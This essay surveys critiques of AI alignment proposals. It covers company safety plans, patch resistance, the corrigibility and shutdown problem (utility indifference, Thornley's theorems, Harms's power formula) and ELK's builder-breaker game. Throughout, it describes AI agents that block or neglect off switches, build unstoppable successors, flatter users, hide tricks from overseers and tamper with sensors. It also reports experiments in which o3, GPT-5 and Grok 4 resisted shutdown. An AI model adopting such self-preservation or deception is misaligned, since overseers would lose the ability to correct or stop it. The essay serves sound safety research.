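Leake splits the work into two problems: making the formula identify the right people in the right world, and making the AI good at finding high-scoring actions. She wants researchers to solve each problem assuming the other is solved, rather than switch between them whenever one becomes difficult. This rule addresses Yudkowsky's complaint about amplification, that a reply to one objection could quietly undo the reply to another.

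Critics therefore have definite targets. They could look for a hypothesis under which the formula picks out the wrong people, or for a disastrous action that it scores highly. They could also question the assumption that developers can seal off the AI so well that its chosen action is its only influence on the world. Leake relies heavily on this assumption, because she thinks an AI that could escape would take over the world to get more computing power.

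But the formula cannot establish that the people it picks out would choose well, so the most important claim remains informal. The other half of the plan, a way to build such a powerful problem-solver, is also missing. Leake believes that if anyone published such a method before the world was safe, everybody would soon die. Outsiders could not safely check the method even if someone had it, and she offers no substitute for the public cryptanalysis that a cipher gets.

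### When the critic has to supply the missing parts

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton predict that AI agents will learn mostly from their own experience. The agents' rewards would come from real-world measurements, such as profits or exam results. To keep an agent from optimizing the wrong measurement, Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network to compute the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. If a user wants to get fitter, the reward might combine her heart rate, sleep and daily steps. Her reported satisfaction would adjust the combination over time.

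Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agreed that powerful AI may well take this form, but argued that Silver and Sutton had no workable way to make such agents care about people.

Silver and Sutton's essay describes the reward scheme in only a few paragraphs, so anyone who wants to test Byrnes's conclusion has to fill in the missing details first. If the reward depends mostly on the measurements, the agent could do well by tampering with the step counter. If it depends more on the user's satisfaction, the agent could flatter her or pressure her into giving a good report. Silver and Sutton expect people to correct the reward when such problems arise, though they admit that there is no guarantee of perfect alignment. But people have to notice the tricks before they can correct the reward, and an agent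 that plans ahead may have a reason to hide them, since a correction would stop them from increasing its reward.

These three small refutations address versions that the critic wrote herself, so Silver and Sutton could reasonably say that they had none of them in mind. Still, the exercise shows that a fourth version would need a reward that the agent cannot raise by deceiving the person who corrects it. Silver and Sutton have not described such a reward, so their brief account gives little reason to think that the problem is close to solved.

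### What the leading companies have published

Google DeepMind has published one of the more explicit company plans. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call their approach exploratory and expect it to change. They plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that matches or exceeds the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leave the new risks a superintelligence might bring for later work.

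The proposal sets out two lines of defence against a misaligned model. Developers would first try to train an aligned model, using AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. In case that fails, they would also monitor what the model does and limit what it can access, as a company might with an insider it doesn't trust. Much of the proposal is still a sketch, because it includes techniques that researchers have not yet made work on very capable systems.

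The plan for misuse is closer to a procedure. Developers test whether a model has a dangerous capability, compare its score with a threshold set in advance, and add protections if the score is higher. A separate team then attacks those protections. Because real attackers may try much harder, Shah and colleagues suggest giving this team advantages such as full knowledge of the defences. They say such tests can measure how hard it is to get at a dangerous capability, but concede that researchers do not yet know how to turn this into an estimate of overall risk.

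DeepMind also states its background assumptions. One is continuity, meaning that AI's general abilities will not jump suddenly if developers add computing power and research effort gradually, though DeepMind says progress may still be very fast in calendar time. Continuity matters because it allows DeepMind to test the approach on each generation of models and plan only a few steps ahead. A critic could therefore weaken the plan by finding evidence of sudden jumps, however DeepMind filled in the unspecified details.

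OpenAI's 2022 plan was to train models with human feedback, then train AI to help people evaluate other AI, and finally have AI do alignment research. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, disagreed with this approach. But in a post that their co-worker Rob Bensinger wrote up, they strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish its plan and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same.

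Søren Elverlin (2023), in *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone*, judged OpenAI's plan by the S.M.A.R.T. management checklist, which requires goals to be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. He complained that OpenAI described its goals in five words, had no good way to measure them, and gave no criteria for moving from one phase to the next. A commenter replied that OpenAI might still be making the plan more specific and deserved credit for sharing what it had.

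Part of that criticism is now out of date. Elverlin imagined OpenAI's alignment team asking to halt work on more capable models, and doubted that the chief executive would agree. He had no published rule to examine, but the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework specifies who decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders can accept or reject it, and a board committee can reverse their decision. Critics can now object to a particular clause, such as the leaders' power to overrule the advisers.

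The framework contains much less about how to align a model. OpenAI has also published a statement of its safety philosophy, which includes keeping humans in control. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a critical response, predicts that competition will push people to remove humans from the loop as soon as those humans stop contributing. It asks what the plan is then, which a statement of principles doesn't answer.

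Anthropic's bumpers essay is a sketch, while its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles dangerous models, describes assessments and approvals in detail.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The institute is a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, and it recruited seven outside experts as reviewers. One category, existential safety, asks how well a company has prepared for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. It has four criteria:

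- whether the company has published a credible, detailed strategy for preventing catastrophe, including plans for alignment and control
- whether it monitors and restricts its models when its own staff use them
- whether it publishes relevant safety research
- whether it supports safety research by outsiders

Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. Written safety frameworks received higher grades, with a B− for Anthropic, a C+ for OpenAI and a C for Google DeepMind. The reviewers found that even these three had "no explicit safety strategy" for existential risk. They attributed the three companies' higher scores to their research and their support for outsiders.

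The finding is surprising for DeepMind, given Shah and colleagues' paper. It makes more sense as a complaint about superintelligence, which the paper mostly leaves for later, but the grade doesn't show whether the reviewers meant that. The Future of Life Institute set no fixed weights for the four criteria, averaged the reviewers' marks and kept the individual marks confidential. A D could mean that a plan is vague, or that it is clear and the reviewers think it would fail. The index is therefore better evidence that independent experts are unimpressed than that the plans are imprecise.

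### A changed promise is not a changed scheme

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing on its own if it could not make its models safe enough. Version 3.0 replaced this with a promise to consider pausing, depending partly on what competitors do. One of the index's reviewers wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse it. The institute also reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pledges to pause.

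Anthropic's retreat from pausing did not change how the company trains or monitors a model, so it is not another case of revising an alignment proposal under pressure. Any evidence a critic had that a certain kind of training produces deceptive models would be just as good after the rewrite, and the rewrite would not make up for a lack of evidence.

The rewrite does affect arguments about what happens if the technical work fails. Anyone who accepted an unproven training method because Anthropic had promised to stop if the evidence turned bad has lost a reason for accepting it. The method itself has not changed, just as a cipher stays the same when its designer withdraws an offer to replace broken products, even though her customers are less safe. Changes to methods and changes to promises also call for different evidence. Researchers can test a training method by experiment, while people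 judge a promise by whether the company keeps it and who can hold the company to it.

Some parts of the new policy are at least as strict as before. Under version 3.2, dated April 2026, Anthropic will commission an outside review about once a year. The review will check whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because its competitors pose greater risks anyway, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve.

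AI companies' promises can also be too vague for anyone to tell whether they have been broken. In 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, provided that leading companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on verifiable terms. The Future of Life Institute noted that the proposals did not define what would start a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

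### How much does vagueness count against a plan?

The most forceful criticism of alignment proposals as vague comes from Yudkowsky and Soares in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare AI alignment to alchemy, and say that companies offer lofty ideals instead of the engineering designs a mature field would have. In their view, a company with no detailed account of how its AI will stay under control should not be building a superintelligence.

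The best reply is that leaving some choices open is sensible, because a detailed plan for a distant system would be mostly guesswork. If abilities grow continuously, developers can try their methods on today's models, find out what goes wrong and use what they learn to fill in the next part of the plan. Shah and colleagues defend their approach in roughly this way. Yudkowsky's own CEV also leaves its hardest parts for later, although he does not recommend building it first.

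This reply depends both on continuity and on the failures that matter showing up while developers can still correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares think some will not, because an AI too weak to escape human control gives little evidence about how it would behave once it could escape. If they are right, developers might fix every fault they observe and not encounter the fatal one until they have a system they cannot switch off.

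The charge of vagueness does not settle that dispute, because a plan with gaps could still work. Yudkowsky and Soares need their separate arguments about superintelligence to show that the plans would fail. But a company that asks the public to accept a serious risk because it has a plan must give critics enough detail to check that plan. None of the three leading companies has yet done so for systems beyond human ability.

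## Why do some objections return after every patch?

A detailed plan gives critics something to test, but a repair to it may still fail. Some objections come back in a new form each time a designer answers them. Arbital's *Patch resistance* calls a difficulty patch-resistant if most simple fixes only move it somewhere else. The term implies that people should distrust easy solutions, though the difficulty may still be solvable.

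Arbital traces patch resistance to two causes. First, some steps, such as staying switched on, help with almost any goal. If designers block one way of staying on, the AI still has a reason to stay on and can look for another way. Second, what people want may be too complicated to write down. Designers then use a simpler description, such as "make people happy", and the outcome that scores highest on it is one that nobody wants. Correcting the description changes which outcome scores highest, but the new one is probably bad too.

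### Forbidding the best plan

An optimiser is a system that searches for the plan with the highest score. If its designers forbid that plan, it takes the best one they still allow, which is often very similar. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an AI that tries to maximise human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As its programmers gradually make it more capable, it starts to consider other plans. In the example, the programmers see each of the first six bad plans before the AI carries it out, which is a generous assumption.

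| The AI plans to | The programmers forbid |
|---|---|
| Give people heroin | Giving people heroin (a penalty of 100 points) |
| Give people cocaine | Giving people cocaine, marijuana and other listed drugs |
| Invent a happiness drug that is not on the list | Forcing any mind-altering drug on people |
| Build a separate machine that gives people heroin | Forcing heroin on people by means of any machine |
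| Pay humans to give people heroin | Forcing such drugs on people at all, with an exception for decent psychiatric care |
| Advertise heroin so that people take it willingly | Persuading people to use drugs (another 100 points) |
| Alter people's brains to produce extreme amounts of natural opiates | Nothing, because the AI is now too capable for them to edit |

After the sixth patch, the AI goes back to helping landladies, and the programmers can't distinguish this from success. But the AI chose heroin because heroin makes people feel happy, and no patch changed that reason. Each patch penalized a few plans but left similar ones as attractive as before.

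Arbital lists three conditions under which to expect an objection to return after a patch. First, the AI chooses plans by searching for good results, so when one plan is forbidden, a similar one can serve the same purpose. Second, the AI has too many options for anyone to check. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, a programmer who forbids the centre square can inspect the other eight and confirm that none of them works like the centre. Third, the programmers lack an exact definition of success. Chess programmers have one, so they don't have to keep forbidding bad ways to win. A critic who predicts that an objection will return should show that the proposal meets these conditions.

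Similarly, when a government bans a profitable practice, businesses may adopt one that barely complies with the new law. Computer programs have also exploited revised rules. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame whose rules required each fleet to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships for this, so that damaged ships at the front could swap places with fresh ones. The organisers made swapping slower from 1982. Lenat reported that the new rules created more loopholes than they closed, including one in which a damaged ship sank itself to avoid slowing the fleet.

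Christiano agreed with the basic point but doubted that it would matter much. In a comment on the Arbital article, he wrote that nobody reasonable would build an AI to maximise something subject to a list of exceptions, because such a design looks doomed from the start. He took the problem as an argument against that whole approach. The article's author suspected that approval-directed agents, such as Christiano's Arthur, would have the same problem once somebody filled in more of their design. Neither writer could settle the matter while that design was incomplete.

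### Why an agent would block its off switch

Arbital also tells a story about a shutdown button. Programmers write a shutdown function, and the AI deletes it. They deduct a million points for deleting it, so the AI arranges to restart after each shutdown. They add the same penalty for restarting, so it builds a separate agent to carry on its work. A sceptic could reply that better programmers would have written a better penalty.

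Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, replaced the story with a mathematical problem. Their agent acts, observes whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. It has a normal goal, which may be flawed, and a shutdown goal. They wanted to combine the two so that the agent would meet five conditions:

1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
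2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Suppose the agent values continuing to run at 100 and being switched off at 0, and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. Leaving the button alone has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. If blocking the button lowers the agent's score by 1, blocking has a value of 99. The agent therefore prefers to block the button, even without a survival instinct.

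A penalty of 60 for blocking would reduce that 99 to 39 and make blocking unattractive. But the agent could still gain almost 50 from any low-effort method that falls outside the programmers' definition of blocking. Soares and colleagues objected to penalties even when the agent would find no such method, because they thought it was a mistake to build a system that searches for ways to harm its makers and then rely on the search failing.

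They tried instead to remove the motive by compensating the agent for a shutdown. The table shows the agent's expected payoff under different amounts of compensation if it can also spend 1 to press the button itself.

| Payment for being switched off | Leave the button alone | Spend 1 to block it | Spend 1 to press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | **99** | −1 |
| 60 | 80 | **99** | 59 |
| 100 | **100** | 99 | 99 |
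| 150 | 125 | 99 | **149** |

Soares and colleagues proved in general that an agent will sacrifice something to make a button press less likely if its reward for the press is too low, and more likely if the reward is too high. Too high a reward is dangerous because an agent that can't reach the button might do something terrible so that people press it.

Even a correct payment can become wrong. If the agent wins a lottery and running on becomes worth 300, a payment of 100 gives it 200 for leaving the button alone and 299 for blocking it. A technique from the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, called utility indifference, therefore recalculates the payment for every action:

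payment = (expected value of running on, if nobody presses) − (expected value of shutting down, if somebody does)

The agent now expects the same total utility whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that it would still shut down on command and would not give up any utility to change the chance of a press.

Compensation for being switched off has to be calculated from the right moment. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that gives the agent the reward it would expect once it had reached the button. Suppose a route past the button leads to a reward of 60 and a route around it leads to 100. On the first route, the agent would receive 60 whether or not someone switched it off, so it has no reason to resist. But it has a reason to take the route around the button.

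### Why the agent then neglects the button

Suppose the shutdown button will fail unless the agent gives up 1 unit of value to maintain it. If the agent maintains the button, continuing to run is worth 99, and compensation makes being shut down worth 99 too. If it doesn't, both are worth 100, so it lets the button fail.

Adding a penalty to the shutdown goal doesn't help. If a failed shutdown scores −1,000, the compensating term becomes 100 − (−1,000) = 1,100, which brings the total back to exactly 100. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent will always accept any loss to its ability to shut down in exchange for a small gain for its normal goal. In their example, an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site would not accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the button.

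The repair itself causes this fault. The added utility makes shutdown no worse for the agent than continuing to run, which removes its motive to block the button but also its reason to prepare for shutdown. Soares and colleagues noticed that their fourth and fifth conditions conflict, because an agent can't pursue its normal goal exactly as before and also use resources to stay easy to switch off. Nobody had specified how much of its resources the agent should use for this, either.

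They found another fault. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether continuing to run is worth 200 or 0. An agent that only watches the toss expects 100. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of continuing to run, given that the button is unpressed, rises to 200. The agent receives the same 200 as compensation when the arm presses the button. It therefore builds the arm, as though pressing the button after tails could change how the coin landed.

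Soares and colleagues thought that calculating the expected values differently might fix the coin problem, but that the problem of the neglected button would be harder to fix. They concluded that the shutdown problem remained wide open.

Causal indifference, a later revision of utility indifference, changes how the designers remove the agent's incentive to influence the shutdown instruction. According to *Human Control* (2023), it gives an agent a reason to stay prepared for shutdown and to avoid building other agents that won't obey, neither of which utility indifference did. *Human Control* also criticises utility indifference for giving an agent no reason to make sure it receives the correct instruction, but doesn't list a fix for this among causal indifference's improvements.

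### A proof that depends on a friendly world

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, kept the compensating payment but changed the mathematical model around it. He simulated an agent that runs a car factory. It earns 1 point for each electric car and 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to stop petrol production, after which it loses 2 points for each petrol car. Without the payment, the agent diverts some production capacity to lobbying people to press the button later. With the payment, it builds petrol cars without lobbying and switches to electric ones after the button is pressed.

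Holtman argued that part of the earlier failure came from treating the agent's goals as something outside the world that nothing could alter, which gave the agent no reason to protect them. He put the goals inside the simulated world, where accidents or other agents could change them. His agent generally protects its goals, including its shutdown rule, because a successor with different goals would usually score worse by the agent's current goals.

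But the agent still neglected the equipment it would need after the button was pressed. In one simulation, it would not give up even one car to avoid later losing the ability to build electric cars. Holtman therefore added a sixth condition, which requires the agent to maintain whatever it needs for a minimally successful shutdown, and a penalty of 10,000 points whenever it fails to do so. In the earlier example, neglecting the button would now score 100 − 10,000 points, so the agent would give up 1 point to maintain it.

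This repair reintroduces the problem of describing what people want. Holtman's penalty discourages the agent from building an unstoppable assembly line for petrol cars, but not one for petrol engines, because the shutdown goal counts only finished cars. He expected advanced agents to keep control of any agents they built even without this penalty, since they might want to reassign them later. He relied on this expectation to satisfy the fourth condition, but did not prove it.

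Holtman was open about other limits:

- If disabling the button happens to increase car production by even 1%, the agent disables it. Designers have to make the button costly to tamper with.
- In one simulation, a visitor offers the agent free petrol cars to delete its payment rule. The agent refuses four cars and accepts six. An extra penalty of 10,000 points raises the price to between 5,004 and 5,006 cars, but a large penalty could also lead it to spend heavily on protecting itself from meteorites, or make it easy to blackmail.
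- The proof assumes that the agent always has a best action that leaves its goals intact, and that the rest of the world can't react to which goals it has.

Holtman says that his agent satisfies all five original conditions and a sixth of his own. *Human Control*, published four years later, says that no algorithm so far satisfies all of Soares and colleagues' criteria. The disagreement may be about whether Holtman's assumption about other agents is good enough. The list of conditions may also be incomplete, because Holtman later described an agent that provably satisfies all six but accepts correction less readily than people would like.

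### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley tried to find out which agents have the problem at all. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considers an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. He proves three theorems, each under stated conditions. Roughly, they are:

- An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it.
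- An agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
- A patient agent will pay costs now to influence whether anyone presses the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will pay.

Soares and colleagues' theorems apply to agents that maximise expected utility, while Thornley's apply to a wider class. A designer who wants to be sure that an agent won't interfere with its shutdown button must therefore make it violate at least one of Thornley's conditions. Thornley suggested checking, for each condition, whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it and whether the violation would help. On a quick look, he found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes.

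Thornley's own proposal relies on a distinction between indifference and what he calls a preferential gap. An agent that is indifferent between two options will choose either one if it is improved slightly. But someone with a preferential gap between careers in law and music probably still can't decide after a law firm adds £1 to the salary.

He proposed giving an agent preferences only between histories of the same length. It would want to do as well as possible in a short life and as well as possible in a long one, without preferring either life to the other. In the running example, it has no preference between a shutdown worth 0 and a longer run worth 100, and it still has none if the longer run becomes worth 300. Designers therefore don't need to add compensation or keep it up to date.

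Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues tested this by training agents to collect coins on a small grid, where pressing certain buttons makes the game last longer. Thorstad describes the two scores they used in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). An agent scores highest on neutrality if it is equally likely to choose each available length. Its usefulness score is the number of coins it collects compared with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

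Thorstad objects that this definition of usefulness leaves out a large loss. Suppose a short game contains 1 coin and a long one contains 100. An ordinary agent would choose the long game and collect 100. A neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages 50.5, yet it counts as perfectly useful because it collects every coin available at each length. The loss grows with the prize in the long game. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness.

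The neglected button also remains a problem. Thornley wants agents that leave the button working and under human control, but unlike Soares and colleagues, he doesn't require them to repair it. An agent that follows his rule has no reason to spend 1 on maintenance, because doing so makes it worse off at every trajectory length.

### Would a capable agent really resist?

Thorstad also questions whether Thornley's theorems show that shutdown would be difficult in a catastrophe. Thorstad's dog prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it, but drops it when asked. Likewise, an agent might prefer to keep running until somebody tells it to stop. The request is evidence that something has gone wrong. If it convinces the agent that continuing is worth −200 instead of 100, the agent will prefer shutdown, which is worth 0, and have no reason to resist.

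Soares and colleagues had already found a weakness in agents that are uncertain about their goals. Suppose designers tell an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect it to respond when they complain. The AI would learn which drugs people find most satisfying, but it would still resist a shutdown meant to stop it from drugging them. It treats human reactions as evidence about how to pursue its goal, when the goal itself is wrong. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes the related criticism that the best-known result about such agents assumes an AI that is already trying to do what a human wants.

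Thorstad thinks the gap is smaller than this suggests. An agent may fail to do everything people want and still care enough to heed an urgent warning that it is about to cause a catastrophe. He argues that Thornley would need to show that agents will care much less about people than that. The shutdown problem is therefore most serious when an AI's goal is badly wrong, which is also when people most need the shutdown button.

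Experiments on language models offer some evidence. Thorstad reports a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three models released in 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A clearer instruction reduced Grok 4's rate to 67%, and one giving shutdown priority over everything else reduced it to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that explaining how to comply, or why people wanted the shutdown, eliminated resistance in the three models they tested.

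In these experiments, resistance did not keep returning after each patch, which counts against the idea that today's models persistently pursue survival. But the researchers looked for one kind of resistance in a harmless task, so they would not have seen a model adopt a subtler kind.

### Two proposals from 2025

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent a small set of safety values, each scored by a separately learned part of the system called a head. One theorem proves exact corrigibility for a single round of a game in which an AI can accept or avoid being switched off. Another covers the case where utility indifference failed, in which agents create further agents over many rounds. It limits the probability that they violate any safety condition, if each head's error stays within a given limit and the agent plans almost optimally.

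Developers still have to train heads that accurate. Nayebi describes this as a standard machine-learning problem and says the design shifts the risk of reward hacking, in which an AI scores well without doing what people intended, to the quality of the training data and tests. The difficulty has moved again, but developers can at least measure some of it. A head's errors will be hardest to measure in situations unlike any they have tested.

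*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes that a model's overriding aim should be to empower particular people to guide, correct and control it. The proposal removes competing goals because they gave earlier agents reasons to avoid shutdown. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, had also written a formula for a person's power over an AI. He later discovered that the formula would give an AI that maximised it a reason to ruin the universe.

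The formula scores two imagined cases by the same values and subtracts the second score from the first. Suppose these values favour gardens. In both cases the person really prefers roads, but she asks for gardens in the first and roads in the second. An obedient AI gives her what she asks for each time. If the gardens score 10 and the roads score 0, her power is 10 − 0 = 10. But an AI could obey only when her request doesn't match her real values, and wreck everything when it does. If a wrecked world scores −100, her power rises to 10 − (−100) = 110. People usually ask for what they really want, so this AI would usually wreck everything.

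Harms considered two patches. Removing the subtraction would stop the AI from gaining by making the second case worse, but an AI given an unclear instruction might then gather power for itself until the meaning became clear. Adding another layer of imagined values seemed to him to complicate the formula without capturing what power means. He recommended keeping the formula only as a warning, and noted that none of the researchers who read it had spotted the flaw, although few had examined the mathematics closely.

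Harms still thinks corrigibility is the right target, but he is now less confident about how developers would reach it. The plan relies on an imperfectly corrigible AI helping people correct its remaining faults. He now warns that a small improvement in corrigibility might require a large change to the system, which could make it worse. When Robert Wiblin interviewed him in October 2025, essentially no researchers had tested the proposal by training a model on it.

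### Can an AI learn what the patches have in common?

Armstrong has suggested a way to avoid endless patching. He imagines a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its programmers forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and they go on to forbid blue vases and then other colours. They could instead have the robot infer the purpose of these patches, which is to stop it from breaking vases. Armstrong points out that even the first patch requires some generalisation, since the robot must recognise white vases in any room and any light. He hoped that an AI with enough examples might infer very different restrictions, such as not imprisoning small children.

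Thorstad gives a reason for optimism in his reply to another shutdown theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that an AI is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training, however strangely that goal applies to new situations. Under this assumption, many of the goals it could learn would lead it to avoid shutdown. Thorstad answers that modern systems learn general concepts, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if its training included no albino snakes.

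The happiness example is a harder test for Armstrong's idea. At least three rules fit all six patches:

- Do not give people drugs or arrange for anyone else to do so.
- Do not make people happy by interfering directly with their brain chemistry.
- Do not do anything that the programmers would notice and forbid.

The AI's seventh plan was to make people's brains produce their own opiates. The rule about drugs arguably allows this, but the rule about brain chemistry forbids it. The rule about being noticed forbids it only if the programmers would find out. The AI can't determine from the patches alone which rule the programmers meant to apply.

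A preference for simple rules works well for vases, because "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. But a commenter on Armstrong's proposal pointed out that the wrong rule is sometimes simpler. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, the simplest rule that fits its rewards may be "get the button pressed". Similarly, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that an AI can't use people's behaviour to work out what they want without some assumptions about them. Armstrong himself asked whether an AI could learn from patches without learning to manipulate the people who write them.

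A language model has an advantage over the AI in Arbital's example. It was trained on a great deal of text about what people value, so it could probably predict that they would object to the seventh plan. That makes the complexity of human wishes less of an obstacle than it seemed when programmers expected to write every rule by hand. But an AI that can predict people's objections may still have a reason to act against them, particularly if it can hide what it does.

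Developers could test Armstrong's idea by training a system on some known faults and checking whether it avoids others they left out of the training. This could show whether the system had learned the narrow rule about drugs or the broader one about brain chemistry. It would be much less likely to show whether the system had learned only to avoid being noticed, because the developers already know about every fault they test. To check for that, they would also have to convince the system that nobody was watching.

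## When have revisions of an alignment proposal made progress?

Soares and colleagues listed five conditions for an agent that accepts shutdown, so anyone could check which of them a proposed fix met. Christiano and Yudkowsky had no such list when they argued about amplification, and they could not agree whether a change to it had helped. Two lines of research that Christiano helped start make revision part of the method, and the researchers publish what each version was supposed to do and how it failed.

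### The builder and the breaker

In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) describes how he tests his own ideas. He thinks of a training algorithm, then tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. One such story rules the algorithm out, even if he doubts it would happen. He also rejects an algorithm if it costs so much more than ordinary training that its users could not compete. He guessed there was a 25–50% chance of finding an algorithm that passes both tests.

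Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, present this habit as a game between a builder and a breaker. They wrote for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, about how to make an AI report what it knows when people can't check the answer themselves. Each round has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case, including how the AI and the people in it reason.
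3. The builder says what the AI ought to learn in that case.
4. The breaker describes something bad that it could learn instead.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's story is implausible, and may demand more detail in order to find an inconsistency.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker has to find another test case, and if the breaker wins, the builder has to propose another strategy. The builder can revise as often as he likes, but each time he first concedes that the previous strategy failed. In the dispute about Hugh and the concealed fraud, nobody could tell whether the auditors were a clarification of the proposal or a patch to it, whereas here the players settle that question before they move on.

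The breaker must argue that the AI understands the question, knows the right answer, and still gives one that is unambiguously wrong. For example, she can use a case in which a thief swaps a diamond for a fake and runs off, but not one in which he replaces the diamond atom by atom over many years, because people could reasonably disagree about whether the original had gone.

### Guarding a diamond

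The paper's running example is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI operates the vault's machinery in ways too complicated for people to follow. The AI's predictor forecasts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the forecasts, and the AI chooses actions whose forecasts they would rate highly. But some actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the fact that the diamond is gone. The builder wants to add a reporter that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

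His opening strategy is to train the reporter on cases so simple that people are sure of the answers, and hope that it still answers honestly in harder ones. The breaker points out that a direct translator, which puts the predictor's knowledge into human terms, would do as well in this training as a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video. The two give the same answers whenever people are right, so training on those cases doesn't favor the translator. If the people who supply the answers make a mistake, the simulator scores higher because it makes the same mistake.

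The builder then has a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and report what she did. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could find. The operator thinks of a few and exploits one. An observer thinks of a few others, sees no sign of them, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the answer wrong, so this strategy defeats the first counterexample.

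The breaker replies with a more patient simulator that reasons as a person would after checking all hundred flaws. It matches the operator's answer whenever the predictor has recognised her trick. Later, the vault's AI might tamper with the vault by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knows. The patient simulator would miss this tampering, which the translator would report.

If the problem is that people know too little, AI assistants could teach them what the vault's AI knows. Christiano and colleagues call the methods for training such assistants, including amplification and debate, "not fully specified". They still let the builder assume that these methods work, and the breaker objects to the amount of computation required. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, an automatic procedure that adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors. A network may acquire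 some knowledge this way with less computation than it would take to explain that knowledge to people. For instance, training a model to predict how a protein folds could take much less computation than training one that can also explain why it folds that way. In that case, teaching people everything the vault's AI knows might take far more computation than training that AI did.

The builder next proposes searching directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would best help them predict the video. But the picture that predicts best might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", so a person who adopted it could predict the video and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room.

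After this the builder stops looking for better training answers and instead penalises reporters that work in a suspicious way. A translator can answer once the predictor has worked out where the diamond is, but a simulator seems to need the finished video, so the builder penalises reporters for relying on results that come late in the predictor's calculation. The breaker imagines a thief who rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to think the diamond is safe, even though the thief may or may not steal it. A reporter that avoids late results can therefore answer "safe" before the predictor has worked out whether the diamond will be stolen.

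The breaker found a counterexample to every strategy, but the revisions made her job harder. At first, her counterexample needed only a reporter that copied people's judgements. After two revisions, it needed an AI whose knowledge takes more work to explain than to acquire, and researchers could investigate whether that would happen. However, needing more assumptions doesn't necessarily make a counterexample less likely to come true, because the most capable systems are also the most likely to know things that nobody can easily explain.

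### What the players may leave vague

Neither player starts with a full specification. The builder usually begins with a general idea that could become many strategies, and the breaker tries to defeat them all at once. If she can't, the builder fills in details to make her job easier. Leaving a choice open usually makes a proposal harder to refute, but here it gives the breaker a chance to refute every version of it. For example, Christiano and colleagues left a huge number of details about the AI assistants unspecified because they believed their counterexample applied regardless of those details.

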